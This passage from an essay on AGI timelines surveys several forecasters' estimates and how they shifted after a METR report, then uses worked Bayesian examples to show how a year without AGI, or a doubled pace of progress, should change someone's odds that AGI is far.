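In August, Halstead gave a 20 per cent chance that the automated coder would not arrive until after January 2035, and AGI would take longer still. The model's estimate was a little over 10 per cent, which he thought too confident. He suggested that AI models' technical skill might improve faster than their ability to reason well about what they know and to do what people want, until those weaknesses held everything else back. He also allowed for unforeseen obstacles. He presumably gives a long wait much less weight now,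 since he joined the November forecast for 2027.

Kwa writes that his dates could slip past 2036 if growth in computing power and research staff slowed around 2030, nobody found a better network design, and companies ran out of new ways to turn money into better models. Slow automation could also delay them that long, but only if combined with steeply diminishing returns. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau before 2030 plausible, along with steady progress and dramatic acceleration.

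A year ago, Dwarkesh Patel expected human-level continual learning to take another five to ten years. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Quickly, There's No Time*, which collects reactions to METR's report on Anthropic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) calls that report the most influential new evidence. When several forecasters change their minds because of one report, their new dates are not independent evidence.

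### Updating on a year without AGI

Suppose someone gives "AGI is near" and "AGI is far" equal odds, and a year passes with strong research tools but no AGI. If AGI is near, it might well have arrived during the year, so let the chance of seeing this be 0.6. If AGI is far, let it be 0.95. By Bayes' rule, the probability that AGI is far becomes

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.6) = 0.61

So the year raises this person's probability from 50 to 61 per cent. A second such year, with the same chances, would raise it to 71 per cent.

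Now suppose that during the first year a leading company also doubles its pace of progress. Let the chance of that be 0.5 if AGI is near and 0.2 if it is far, and treat the two observations as independent once we know which is true. The probability that AGI is far is then

(0.95 × 0.2) / (0.95 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.39

The faster pace has more than cancelled the effect of the year without AGI.

These chances depend on why AGI might be far. The 0.2 suits someone who thinks AGI is far because research is hard to speed up, since a doubled pace would then be a surprise. Someone who expects excellent research tools, but thinks general ability needs something else, such as learning from rare and noisy outcomes, would be much less surprised. If that person puts the chance at 0.4, the same evidence leaves a 56 per cent probability that AGI is far. A faster rise in scores on human-judged work, such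 as the Remote Labor Index, should lower that person's estimate further.
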